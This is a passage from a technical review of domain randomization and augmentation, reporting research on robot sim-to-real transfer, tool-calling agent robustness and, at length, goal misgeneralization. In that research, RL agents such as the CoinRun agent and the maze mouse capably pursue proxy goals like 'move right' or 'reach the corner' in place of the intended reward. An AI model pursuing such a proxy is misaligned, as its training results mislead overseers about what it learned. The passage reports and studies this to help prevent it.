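*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements et al., 2019) distinguishes visual randomization, which should not change the policy, from dynamics randomization, to which the agent should adjust. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) treats spatial settings as a separate group.

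A designer usually wants the policy to be invariant to appearance settings, which include the textures of the walls and table, the colour and position of the lights, and irrelevant objects on the table. Irrelevant objects belong in this group only if they don't obstruct the robot. Jin and colleagues' simulator places them so that they don't overlap with the objects in the task.

Spatial settings include the camera's pose and the height of the table. If the camera moves by a centimetre, the arm should still make the same movement, but the mug appears at different pixels, so the policy has to judge the mug's position relative to the rest of the scene. If the table rises by three centimetres, the gripper has to stop three centimetres higher, so a policy invariant to table height would push the gripper into the tabletop.

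Dynamics settings include friction, mass and motor strength, which a single image rarely reveals.

### Ignoring a setting and adapting to it

Suppose a robot pushes a mug across two kinds of table that look the same and are equally common in training. The right force is 2 newtons on a slippery table and 6 on a sticky one, and the penalty is the square of the error. A policy without memory does best by always pushing with 4 newtons, which gives a penalty of 4 every time. A policy with memory can push with 4 newtons once, infer the kind of table from how far the mug moved, and use the right force from then on, so its penalty is 4 for the first push and 0 afterwards.

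Randomization has made the agent with memory sensitive to friction, as the task requires. Designers who randomize physics therefore often use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

Randomizing appearance doesn't guarantee invariance either. Wall colour is visible in every frame, so even a policy without memory can treat red rooms and blue rooms as separate problems. The objective rewards success in each room, whether or not the agent succeeds in the same way. Slaoui and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world with two equally good paths around a fire and a randomized number that had no effect on the task. Agents trained with randomization took the same path under both values of the number only 86 percent of the time. In a pole-balancing task, the features of an agent trained with random background colours formed separate clusters for a pink and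 a green background, although the poles and carts were in identical positions. Mozifian and colleagues' encoder had the same weakness.

### From object detection to a Rubik's cube

Domain randomization predates deep learning. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to a 1997 proposal by Jakobi, who worked on evolved robot controllers. Jakobi advised completely randomizing every aspect of the simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomizing every aspect that does.

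Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) popularized the method for vision in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They used supervised learning to train a network to locate eight geometric objects, such as a cone and a cube, on a table. The training images came from a fast, unrealistic renderer. Every surface, including the object's, had a random colour, a gradient or a checker pattern, and each scene contained up to ten distractor objects. The camera's position varied within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, its angle by up to 0.1 radians and its field of view by up to 5 percent.

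On 480 real webcam images, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. Some cases were worse, with a mean error of 3.2 centimetres (standard deviation 5.8) for a partly hidden tetrahedron. Because colours were random, the networks could recognise objects only by size and shape. Tobin and colleagues fixed the height of the simulated table because a single uncalibrated camera gives poor information about depth.

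In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomized physics instead. A Fetch arm with seven joints pushed a puck to a random target on a table. The policy received 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck rather than images, and the reward was 0 when the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. According to *Self-Adapting Recurrent Models for Object Pushing from Learning in Simulation* (2020), the resulting policy was very robust, but collecting its experience took about 8 hours on a cluster with 100 processor cores.

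OpenAI combined the two kinds of randomization to train robot hands. A 2018 hand learned to turn an object in its fingers entirely in simulation, with random friction and random object appearance. For the 2019 hand that solved a Rubik's cube, OpenAI stopped fixing the ranges in advance and had the training program widen them as the agent improved. The agent therefore began with nearly constant physics and met extreme settings only after it could handle milder ones.

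### The cost of wide ranges

A designer who is unsure about the real world has reason to make every range wide, but wide ranges make training harder. Mehta and colleagues cite evidence from OpenAI's 2018 hand that the experience an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of randomized settings. They also found that uniform sampling can make an agent lose skills it had learned, because easy and hard environments keep alternating. The finished policies then behave differently from one training run to the next. Wide ranges can also make a policy overcautious. For example, a robot that cannot tell a full mug from an empty one may carry both at the speed safe for the full one.

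Mehta and colleagues propose sampling the difficult settings more often. They illustrate this mainly with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength varies from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weak engines make landing harder, and agents trained with uniform sampling over the whole range failed at the weak end. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the entire range.

A designer rarely knows the hard settings in advance, so active domain randomization searches for them. A second set of policies proposes values of ξ. The agent runs once in the proposed environment and once in a reference environment with default settings, and a classifier learns to predict which environment a run came from. The proposing policies earn more reward when the classifier can easily identify the run from the proposed environment. As the agent masters a setting, its runs there start to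 resemble the reference runs, so the search moves to other settings. On the lander, the search focused first on strong engines and later on weak ones, and the agent performed nearly as well as the one trained on the hand-picked range.

Mehta and colleagues also tested two tasks on real robot arms, with five trained policies per method and 25 random goals for each policy. Active sampling matched or beat uniform sampling, and its results varied less. The classifier is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because an agent that correctly fires a weak engine for longer also produces a run that looks different from the reference. The search also depends on sensible ranges. When the lander's range started at 6, where landing is practically impossible, the search concentrated on the impossible settings and the agent's policy degenerated. This failure exposed the faulty range before anyone tried the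 policy on a robot.

#### Regularized randomization

Slaoui and colleagues address appearance only, and their agent learns the task in a single version of the environment. The simulator also renders each state s in a randomly altered version φ(s), and training minimises

L = L_RL + λ E‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²,

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, f is the network's last hidden layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles DrAC, except that DrAC penalises differences in outputs and this method penalises differences in features. Slaoui and colleagues tried penalising the outputs too, and found that a strong penalty then interfered with learning the task.

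Their pole-balancing experiment compared a narrow range containing an eighth of all background colours with a wide range containing half of them. The ordinary randomized agent learned more slowly on the narrow range and ended with lower scores on the wide one. The regularized agent learned equally well on both. The standard deviation of its value estimates across backgrounds was 3.7, compared with 6.2 for the randomized agent and 10.1 for an agent trained on white alone. In a car-racing game with every colour in the range, the randomized agent failed to learn, while the regularized agent learned to drive and coped with the new colours.

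Slaoui and colleagues also bound how much the return can differ between two versions of the environment, φ₁ and φ₂:

|η₁ − η₂| ≤ 2 r_max K ‖φ₁ − φ₂‖ / (1 − γ)².

Here η₁ and η₂ are the two returns, r_max is the largest possible reward, and K measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change as the image changes. The penalty is meant to tighten the bound by lowering K. The bound is loose, however. At γ = 0.99 the factor 2/(1 − γ)² is 20,000, but two returns can never differ by more than 200 r_max, so the bound is informative only when K is very small or the images are very similar.

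The penalty applies only to colours in the range the designer chose. The regularized and the randomized agents both did badly on backgrounds darker than any in training.

### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, ask how much return an agent loses by training only in simulation. They define the sim-to-real gap as

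Gap(π) = V*(s₁) − V^π(s₁),

where both values refer to the real environment, V* is the return of the best policy for it, V^π is the return of the trained policy, and s₁ is the starting state. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) uses the same measure. With H steps in an episode and at most one unit of reward per step, the worst possible gap is H.

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of environments, one of which is drawn at the start of each episode without the agent being told which. If the set is finite and its members differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows no faster than log³H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, because the agent can work out which environment it is in and then act optimally. If the environments are hard to tell apart, or are infinitely many but vary smoothly, the gap grows roughly as √H. For 10,000 steps,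 √H is 100, or 1 percent of the maximum return, though this calculation omits the bound's constants and logarithmic factors.

These results rest on strong assumptions. One of the simulated environments must match the real one exactly, and training must find the best possible policy with memory. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Chen and colleagues prove that without this last condition the gap can be proportional to H, in which case randomization gives no useful guarantee. The condition excludes environments where mistakes are irreversible. For example, a robot that tests a table's friction by pushing a mug can try again if the mug stops short, but not if the mug falls off the edge and breaks.

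Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, look for the single memoryless feedback rule with the lowest average cost across a range of linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard simplified setting in control theory. They prove that, under their assumptions, drawing new systems at every gradient step leads to a nearly optimal rule. The proof covers only a tiny spread of systems, because the limit on the spread has a factor of 50,000 in its denominator, and they call this condition very restrictive. In an experiment with a pole on a cart, where the pole's length varied from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, drawing new systems gave lower and more consistent costs than using a fixed sample of eight, but took 22 percent more computing time.

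### Which settings matter most on a real robot

The theory gives little guidance on which settings a designer should randomize, and most experiments vary many at once. Jin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained a vision-language-action model, OpenVLA-OFT, on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 100 simulated demonstrations per task for each combination of settings. The model learned by imitation, with no real-world training data. The whole study included more than 10,000 trials on real robots.

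The simulator drew background textures from a library of 11,000 and clutter from 731 objects. It moved the camera by up to 1 centimetre and raised or lowered the table by up to 3 centimetres. In the real trials, the researchers changed the background, lighting, task objects and amount of clutter one at a time, and placed the objects at different positions. The results table gives real-world success rates in percent, with a simple average over the five tasks in the last column.

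| Randomized in training | Click bell | Place cup | Hit block with hammer | Stack bowls | Pick up two bottles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Clutter | 3.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 31.5 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| Background | 11.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 40.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| Camera pose | 23.5 | 17.5 | 4.6 | 42.3 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
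| Table height | 36.9 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 49.6 | 15.4 | 26.6 |
| Height, camera and clutter | 40.0 | 26.3 | 6.5 | 52.7 | 16.5 | 28.4 |
| Height, camera and lighting | 44.2 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 54.6 | 20.0 | 30.8 |
| Height, camera and background | 47.7 | 33.5 | 8.5 | 60.0 | 21.2 | 34.2 |
| All five | 49.7 | 41.0 | 11.5 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 37.8 |

Varying the table height helped most. If the simulated table never moves, a policy can succeed by lowering the gripper to a memorised height. Once the height varies, the policy has to use the image to find the table. Jin and colleagues similarly explain that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the model sees and how it moves. On this account, the largest gain came from teaching the policy to respond to a difference, while varying the settings it was supposed to ignore brought smaller gains. The ranking depends on the range chosen for each setting,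 since there is no common scale for comparing a change of texture with a centimetre of camera movement.

Clutter reduced success the most. Across the five tasks combined, the policy trained with all five settings succeeded in 51 percent of real trials in the standard scene, 45 percent under altered lighting and 25 percent with clutter on the table. Randomizing clutter alone barely raised the average.

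#### Changing the scene within an episode

Jin and colleagues also compared randomizing a setting once per episode with randomizing it at every frame. Randomizing at every frame raised real-world success rates by 2.7 to 8.4 percentage points for camera pose, 1.9 to 12.9 points for background, and at most 2.3 points for lighting, depending on the task. Most of these rates were measured over 260 trials, so chance could account for several points in any single task, but success rose in all five tasks for both camera pose and background.

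A plausible reason is that a wall colour that lasts for a whole episode can identify that episode. A model trained on only 100 demonstrations could learn to associate a particular texture with a particular movement, but not if the texture changes at every frame. Physical parameters such as friction should instead stay fixed within an episode, because an agent can infer them only if they stay constant long enough to measure. Jin and colleagues kept table height and clutter fixed within each episode, since changing them halfway through would disrupt the movement.

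#### Realistic images and reinforcement learning

Tobin and colleagues had succeeded with crude graphics, but Jin and colleagues' model needed better ones. With all five settings randomized, success averaged about 15 percent with the simplest renderer, 30 percent with basic ray tracing and 38 percent with high-quality ray tracing. Jin and colleagues describe the gain from basic to high-quality ray tracing as marginal, but in the cup task it raised success from 23 to 41 percent. Extreme errors in physics did less harm than poor graphics. After training with gravity at 0.05 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.81) and almost no friction, the model still averaged about 30 percent. An imitator may depend less on accurate physics than an agent that learns by trial and error, because it copies recorded movements.

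In a last experiment, Jin and colleagues added reinforcement learning to a slightly different version of the model. Average real-world success rose from 5.6 percent after imitation alone to 33.4 percent after reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator, and to 42.8 percent when the simulator was randomized. Reinforcement learning without randomization came close to the 37.8 percent that imitation had reached with all five settings varied. Practice adds some variation itself, because it exposes a robot to its own errors and to many positions that the demonstrations leave out.

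### Measuring the robot first

An engineer can measure the real friction or mass instead of training for every plausible value. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5, stood in for the real robot, and the engineer's initial guess for both values was 1.0. They varied the number of measurement runs from 0 to 50 and the width of the randomized range from 0 to 50 percent on either side of the estimate, and trained ten policies for each combination.

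Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. Without measurements, every randomization width gave a return between −771 and −717. Without randomization, five measurement runs raised the return to about −420 and ten raised it to −344, but more runs added little. With any real data, randomizing around the estimate lowered the return, by 165 to 198 points at the widest range. Rizvi and Tomar also tried the standard alternative, which uses no measurements and randomizes over a range wide enough to include the true values. It scored −749, because a policy that has to work everywhere in that range is mediocre on any one pendulum.

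The conditions favoured measurement over randomization. The simulator had the right equations, only two parameters were unknown, and Rizvi and Tomar do not report giving the policy a memory to infer them. Real robots also have worn gears, delays and contact forces that no setting of mass and length can reproduce, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful there. Even on the pendulum, randomizing over a wide range helped when the initial guess was very poor and there was no data. They recommend measuring parameters where possible and randomizing whatever remains uncertain.

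Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, calibrate a simulator to the movements of a two-armed mobile robot, then generate about 200,000 trajectories in 100 simulated houses with varied layouts, furniture heights, objects and materials. Without real training data, their model completed an average of 54.4 percent of the steps in five household tasks. A π0.5 model trained further on 200 real demonstrations per task reached 67.8 percent in the kitchen where people had recorded the demonstrations, but only 21.3 percent in a pantry and 29 percent in a real home, while SimVLA maintained its performance in both. Baik and Lee did not test the randomized settings separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

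### Language agents that use tools

Language models that call software tools also train in cleaner conditions than they meet in use. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) alters 199 tool-calling tasks in 22 ways. Some alterations add typos or rephrase the request. Others add a second tool with the same name, give tools misleading names or descriptions, or make the first call fail with an error such as a timeout.

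The tests covered 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Typing errors and rephrasing lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, so the models were already nearly invariant to them. Misleading tool information lowered accuracy by about 40 points and failed calls by about 30, and larger models were not reliably more robust. An agent has to respond to a failed call by trying again, so the failure isn't nuisance variation.

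Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on altered tasks, excluding the failed calls. They call this domain randomization, but editing stored prompts is closer to augmentation, and the failed calls were the part that would have randomized the environment's behaviour. The trained model lost 33.1 points to misleading tool information, compared with 45.0 for the same model trained on clean tasks, and the two had about the same accuracy on unaltered tasks. The loss from duplicate tools did not improve.

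The loss from failed calls also fell, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although training had included no failed calls. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. The model gave up without making another call in 34 percent of its failures on these tasks, down from 47 percent. The gain was smaller on tasks with misleading tool information, where they could compare training with and without that alteration. Accuracy on those tasks was 18.8 percent after clean training, 23.0 percent after training on other kinds of alteration, and 30.3 percent when training also included misleading information.

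## Whether varied training prevents agents from learning the wrong goal

Varied training makes agents more capable in unfamiliar surroundings, but a capable agent can still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. An agent that gets stuck or runs into an enemy has instead lost capability. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

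To make "appears to pursue" precise, the researchers compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path under a mixture of policies that each seek some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under a mixture of policies that follow arbitrary rules with no goal. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, a policy that walked efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, while one that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so in their video-game experiments the researchers judged the goal by where the agent went.

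### A coin at the end of every level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably, but when the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned the proxy goal "move right".

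The training levels had many different layouts, so a general lack of variety was not the problem. Recolouring the walls would not have helped either, because running to the right-hand end earns the full reward whatever their colour. An agent could become perfectly invariant to wall colour and still learn to aim for the right-hand end rather than the coin.

Randomly placing the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents miss it far less often in the test, and doing so in more levels reduced misses further. In levels with a randomly placed coin, an agent that runs right without looking for the coin usually loses the reward.

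*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this point generally in a lemma. Suppose an intended goal and a proxy have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every optimal policy for the proxy does very badly by the intended goal. If we know only that a training method produces a capable agent that does well in training, we can't rule out that the agent pursues the proxy. Variation rules this out only if it includes situations where the two goals require different behaviour, and recolouring any number of levels adds none if the coin is always at the end.

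Image augmentation cannot move the coin in CoinRun, because the simulator sets the coin's position. An editing program could paint the coin somewhere else in a stored frame, but the stored actions and rewards would still correspond to the old position. Domain randomization can move the coin if the designer thinks to randomize its position. Varied table heights helped Jin and colleagues' robot for a similar reason.

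The variation also has to be large enough that following the proxy noticeably reduces reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in successive experiments. The mouse got better at mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse heading for the corner loses little time when the cheese is only a few squares away.

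A proxy can also be a step towards the intended goal. In another maze, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

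#### Actor and critic can learn different proxies

Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's actor and critic networks separately. The critic's estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. Instead, the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

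With the critic-only augmentation that Grooten and Vanschoren recommend for vision-language-action models, the actor can still learn a proxy goal that fits the critic's feedback. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if the critic had learned the true values.

### Colour, shape and chance

Some proxies are features of an object's appearance, which image augmentation can change. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach it). If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal. But every rewarded object in training was a yellow line, so the reward did not favour lines over yellow objects.

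Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from. They noticed that shrinking the image to the agent's 64 by 64 pixel input made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so they redrew both objects and simplified the maze. Most of the first 100 agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

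The agents' preferences arise partly because computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and training levels. Retraining with the same procedure can therefore produce an agent with a different goal, so testing one agent gives a designer only limited information about another trained the same way.

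Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects with various colours and shapes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 combinations. In contrast to the 89 percent result, shape tended to influence the choices more than colour. The 89 percent figure describes one pair of objects in one set-up, so it gives little reason to expect agents in general to prefer colour.

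Brown and Young also trained most of these agents on a second object after the first. Features of the first object kept some of their value even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's new feature much less. Brown and Young did not test proxy goals this way, but if they behave the same way, an agent may still tend to run right after a designer introduces randomly placed coins late in training.

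Randomizing the line's colour during training should make yellow an unreliable cue and leave shape as the better one. A designer who wanted the agent to seek yellow objects would instead have to vary the shape and keep the colour fixed. The augmentation can resolve the ambiguity only because the designer has already decided which feature defines the goal.

### How augmentation changes the feature a network learns

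Augmentation may also help even when the proxy and the goal still appear together in every image. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that it changes how easy each feature is to learn. In their example, a network must recognise cows, most of which stand on grass in the training images. The network may learn to detect grass and memorise the few cows in deserts. Blurring black-and-white versions of the images removes much of the grass's texture, so the cow itself becomes the easier feature to learn, even though the cows stand on grass as often as before.

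Their mathematical model is a two-layer network that sorts images into two classes. Each image contains one of K useful features and a patch of random noise. If a feature appears in a fraction ρ of the n training images, the time needed to learn it is proportional to 1/ρ. The network can also memorise an image by its noise, which takes a time proportional to n/s, where s grows with the strength of the noise. Leaving out constants, it learns the feature first only if

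ρ > s/n.

If n = 1,000 and s = 50, the cutoff is 5 percent. A feature that appears in only 2 percent of the images is too rare, so the network memorises those images instead of learning the feature. If there are ten useful features and the augmentation turns each one into all the others, the dataset grows to 10,000 images, and each feature appears in 10 percent of them. The cutoff falls to 0.5 percent, so the network learns all ten features.

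Shen and colleagues prove a version of this result under strict assumptions. Without augmentation, the network fits every training image but misclassifies about half of the new images that have rare features, whereas augmentation lets it classify almost all new images correctly. The proof covers noise that differs from image to image, and they give only an informal argument for misleading features that recur, such as grass.

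One experiment tested a recurring feature by adding a row of random pixels to some photographs of cats and dogs, always in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. Shifting the row at random by up to two pixels in each pass through the data improved accuracy on test photographs without the row. Accuracy improved even when the shifted row stayed in its original half, so that its position still indicated the class. The shifts made the misleading feature harder to learn without making it less informative.

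By the same reasoning, an augmentation that obscured the end wall in CoinRun might make the coin the easier feature to learn. But it could also make the coin harder to learn than the wall, because the coin is small and a black patch or strong overlay may hide it more often than it hides the wall. An agent can also learn to run right without detecting either. When the proxy and the goal still appear together after augmentation, the effect on which one the agent learns is therefore unpredictable.

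#### The lack of a direct test

There appears to be no published experiment that trains deep reinforcement learning agents with and without image augmentation in a setting like Langosco and colleagues' and measures which goal they pursue. Augmented agents score well on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, but the standard benchmark draws its training and test levels from the same distribution. A proxy that works in training usually works in the test as well, so the scores do not show which goal the agents learned.

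The closest evidence comes from robots that learn by imitation. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0 on two sets of real demonstrations. One set paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out instruction C. The robot was using the viewpoint to choose the task and ignoring the instruction.

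Xing and colleagues measure how closely a relevant factor u, such as the instruction, is tied to an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, by

2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where I is the information that the factors share and H is entropy, a measure of variety. The result is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no instructions or viewpoints in common, it equals 4/(D + 4), where D adds up the entropies of both factors within each dataset.

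If each dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, D is 0 and the measure is 1. The measure falls to 1/3 when each dataset has four equally common instructions and four equally common viewpoints, because every entropy is then 2 bits and D is 8. The shared information I is still exactly one bit, since the viewpoint identifies the dataset and therefore which four instructions are possible. To remove this shared information, a designer has to make the datasets overlap, for example by recording every instruction from every viewpoint.

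Xing and colleagues reduced the reliance on such cues, both in simulation and on a real robot, by using augmentations chosen to make each dataset more varied and the datasets more similar to one another. This is good evidence that image augmentation can weaken a proxy that appears in the image. However, their robots learned by copying demonstrations, not from reward, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

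*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concludes that more robot data reduces shortcuts only when the added data varies in the relevant ways. It also discusses removing the misleading input. One method drops the wrist camera's images while the gripper is closed. Removing a camera permanently, however, can deprive the robot of information it needs for other tasks.

### Levels that expose a proxy goal

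Designers often do not know which proxy goal an agent might learn, so they cannot specify the situations that would expose it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study whether training can find those situations automatically. They cite an earlier warning that making an agent more robust without correcting its goal could make outcomes worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more skillfully.

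A level θ is one configuration of the environment. V(π;θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level under the intended goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V*(θ) is the best possible return. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a V(π;θ) more than C below V*(θ). If the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

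Suppose a fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the levels the agent meets after training are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. Plain domain randomization maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of training levels. Real training runs don't reach the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of it.

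#### Why the average return allows the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy π is optimal for the proxy goal after training and satisfies both

V(π;train) ≥ V*(train) − ε and V(π;deploy) < V*(deploy) − βC,

where "train" and "deploy" stand for averages over the two distributions. In words, the policy passes as near-optimal in training but pursues the proxy afterwards and loses a large part of the intended reward.

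If 10 of 1,000 training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, α is 1 percent. In this simplified example, a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, regardless of the time taken. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, while one that goes to the cheese scores 1. With a tolerance of 2 percent, any score of at least 0.98 counts as near-optimal, including the corner-seeking mouse's. If the cheese is always away from the corner after training, and the corner-seeking mouse never comes across it on the way, that mouse's score drops to 0.

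The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass. Whether training produces it depends on which features the network learns most easily. If the fraction of distinguishing levels rises to 10 percent, the corner-seeking mouse scores 0.90 and no longer passes.

#### Why the worst-case regret does not

Regret is the return that the agent misses in a level compared with the best possible policy:

G(π;θ) = V*(θ) − V(π;θ).

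Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if

max_θ G(π;θ) ≤ min_π′ max_θ G(π′;θ) + ε,

then V(π;deploy) ≥ V*(deploy) − ε, whatever mixture of these levels the agent meets after training.

The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of levels. In the maze example, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever it misses cheese it could have reached. That is 50 times the tolerance ε, so one such maze rules out the policy, however rare that maze is in ordinary training.

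The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot observe everything. If two tables look alike but differ in friction, no robot can choose the best first push on both, so some regret is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases by adding a term to the permitted loss. The term is large if the hardest mixture of levels has much more unavoidable regret than the levels the agent meets later.

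Training on the levels with the lowest return fails to isolate an agent's weaknesses, because it also selects levels that no agent can solve. In some mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scores 0 and the mouse learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low return, unsolvable mazes made up about 80 percent of the stored levels for most training distributions, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary samples with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Selecting by regret discards unsolvable mazes, which have zero regret because no policy could do better.

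### Selecting training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three kinds of maze. They varied the fraction of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, and also tested 0 and 100 percent for comparison. The table's last column gives the approximate percentage at which plain randomization stopped producing agents with the wrong goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Percentage needed |
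|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | 10 |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1 |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 |

Below these percentages, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found that 2 percent was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun, so the percentage needed depends on the environment.

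Whether varied training works also depends on how easy the proxy is to detect. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation contained six identical copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With only one copy of each, even plain randomization at low percentages made the agent fairly robust. Adding copies of the dish's position made the agent much more likely to learn the wrong goal. This fits Shen and colleagues' argument that a network tends to learn the easier feature.

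#### How the selection works

The regret-based methods belong to a family called unsupervised environment design, in which a program chooses the training levels. Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It alternates at random between two steps:

1. It samples new levels from the ordinary distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates.
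2. It trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their estimates.

Suppose the program samples 100,000 mazes, 1 percent of which have cheese away from the corner. A mouse that has mastered ordinary mazes has almost no regret in them, so the 1,000 mazes with cheese elsewhere can all stay in the store, where they make up about a quarter of the levels instead of a hundredth. The program also replays high-regret levels more often. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret in those 1,000 mazes falls, and other levels can replace them.

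ACCEL, the more advanced method, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments the edits never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels from those it had already stored, but it couldn't turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

Regret-based selection chooses training environments by how much reward the agent loses, which is a more direct sign of a wrong goal than the unusual runs used by Mehta and colleagues' active domain randomization.

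Both methods have to estimate the best possible return in each level. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also computed the exact value with a program that solved each maze. For Keys and Chests, this program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting the objects.

#### Where it worked and where it failed

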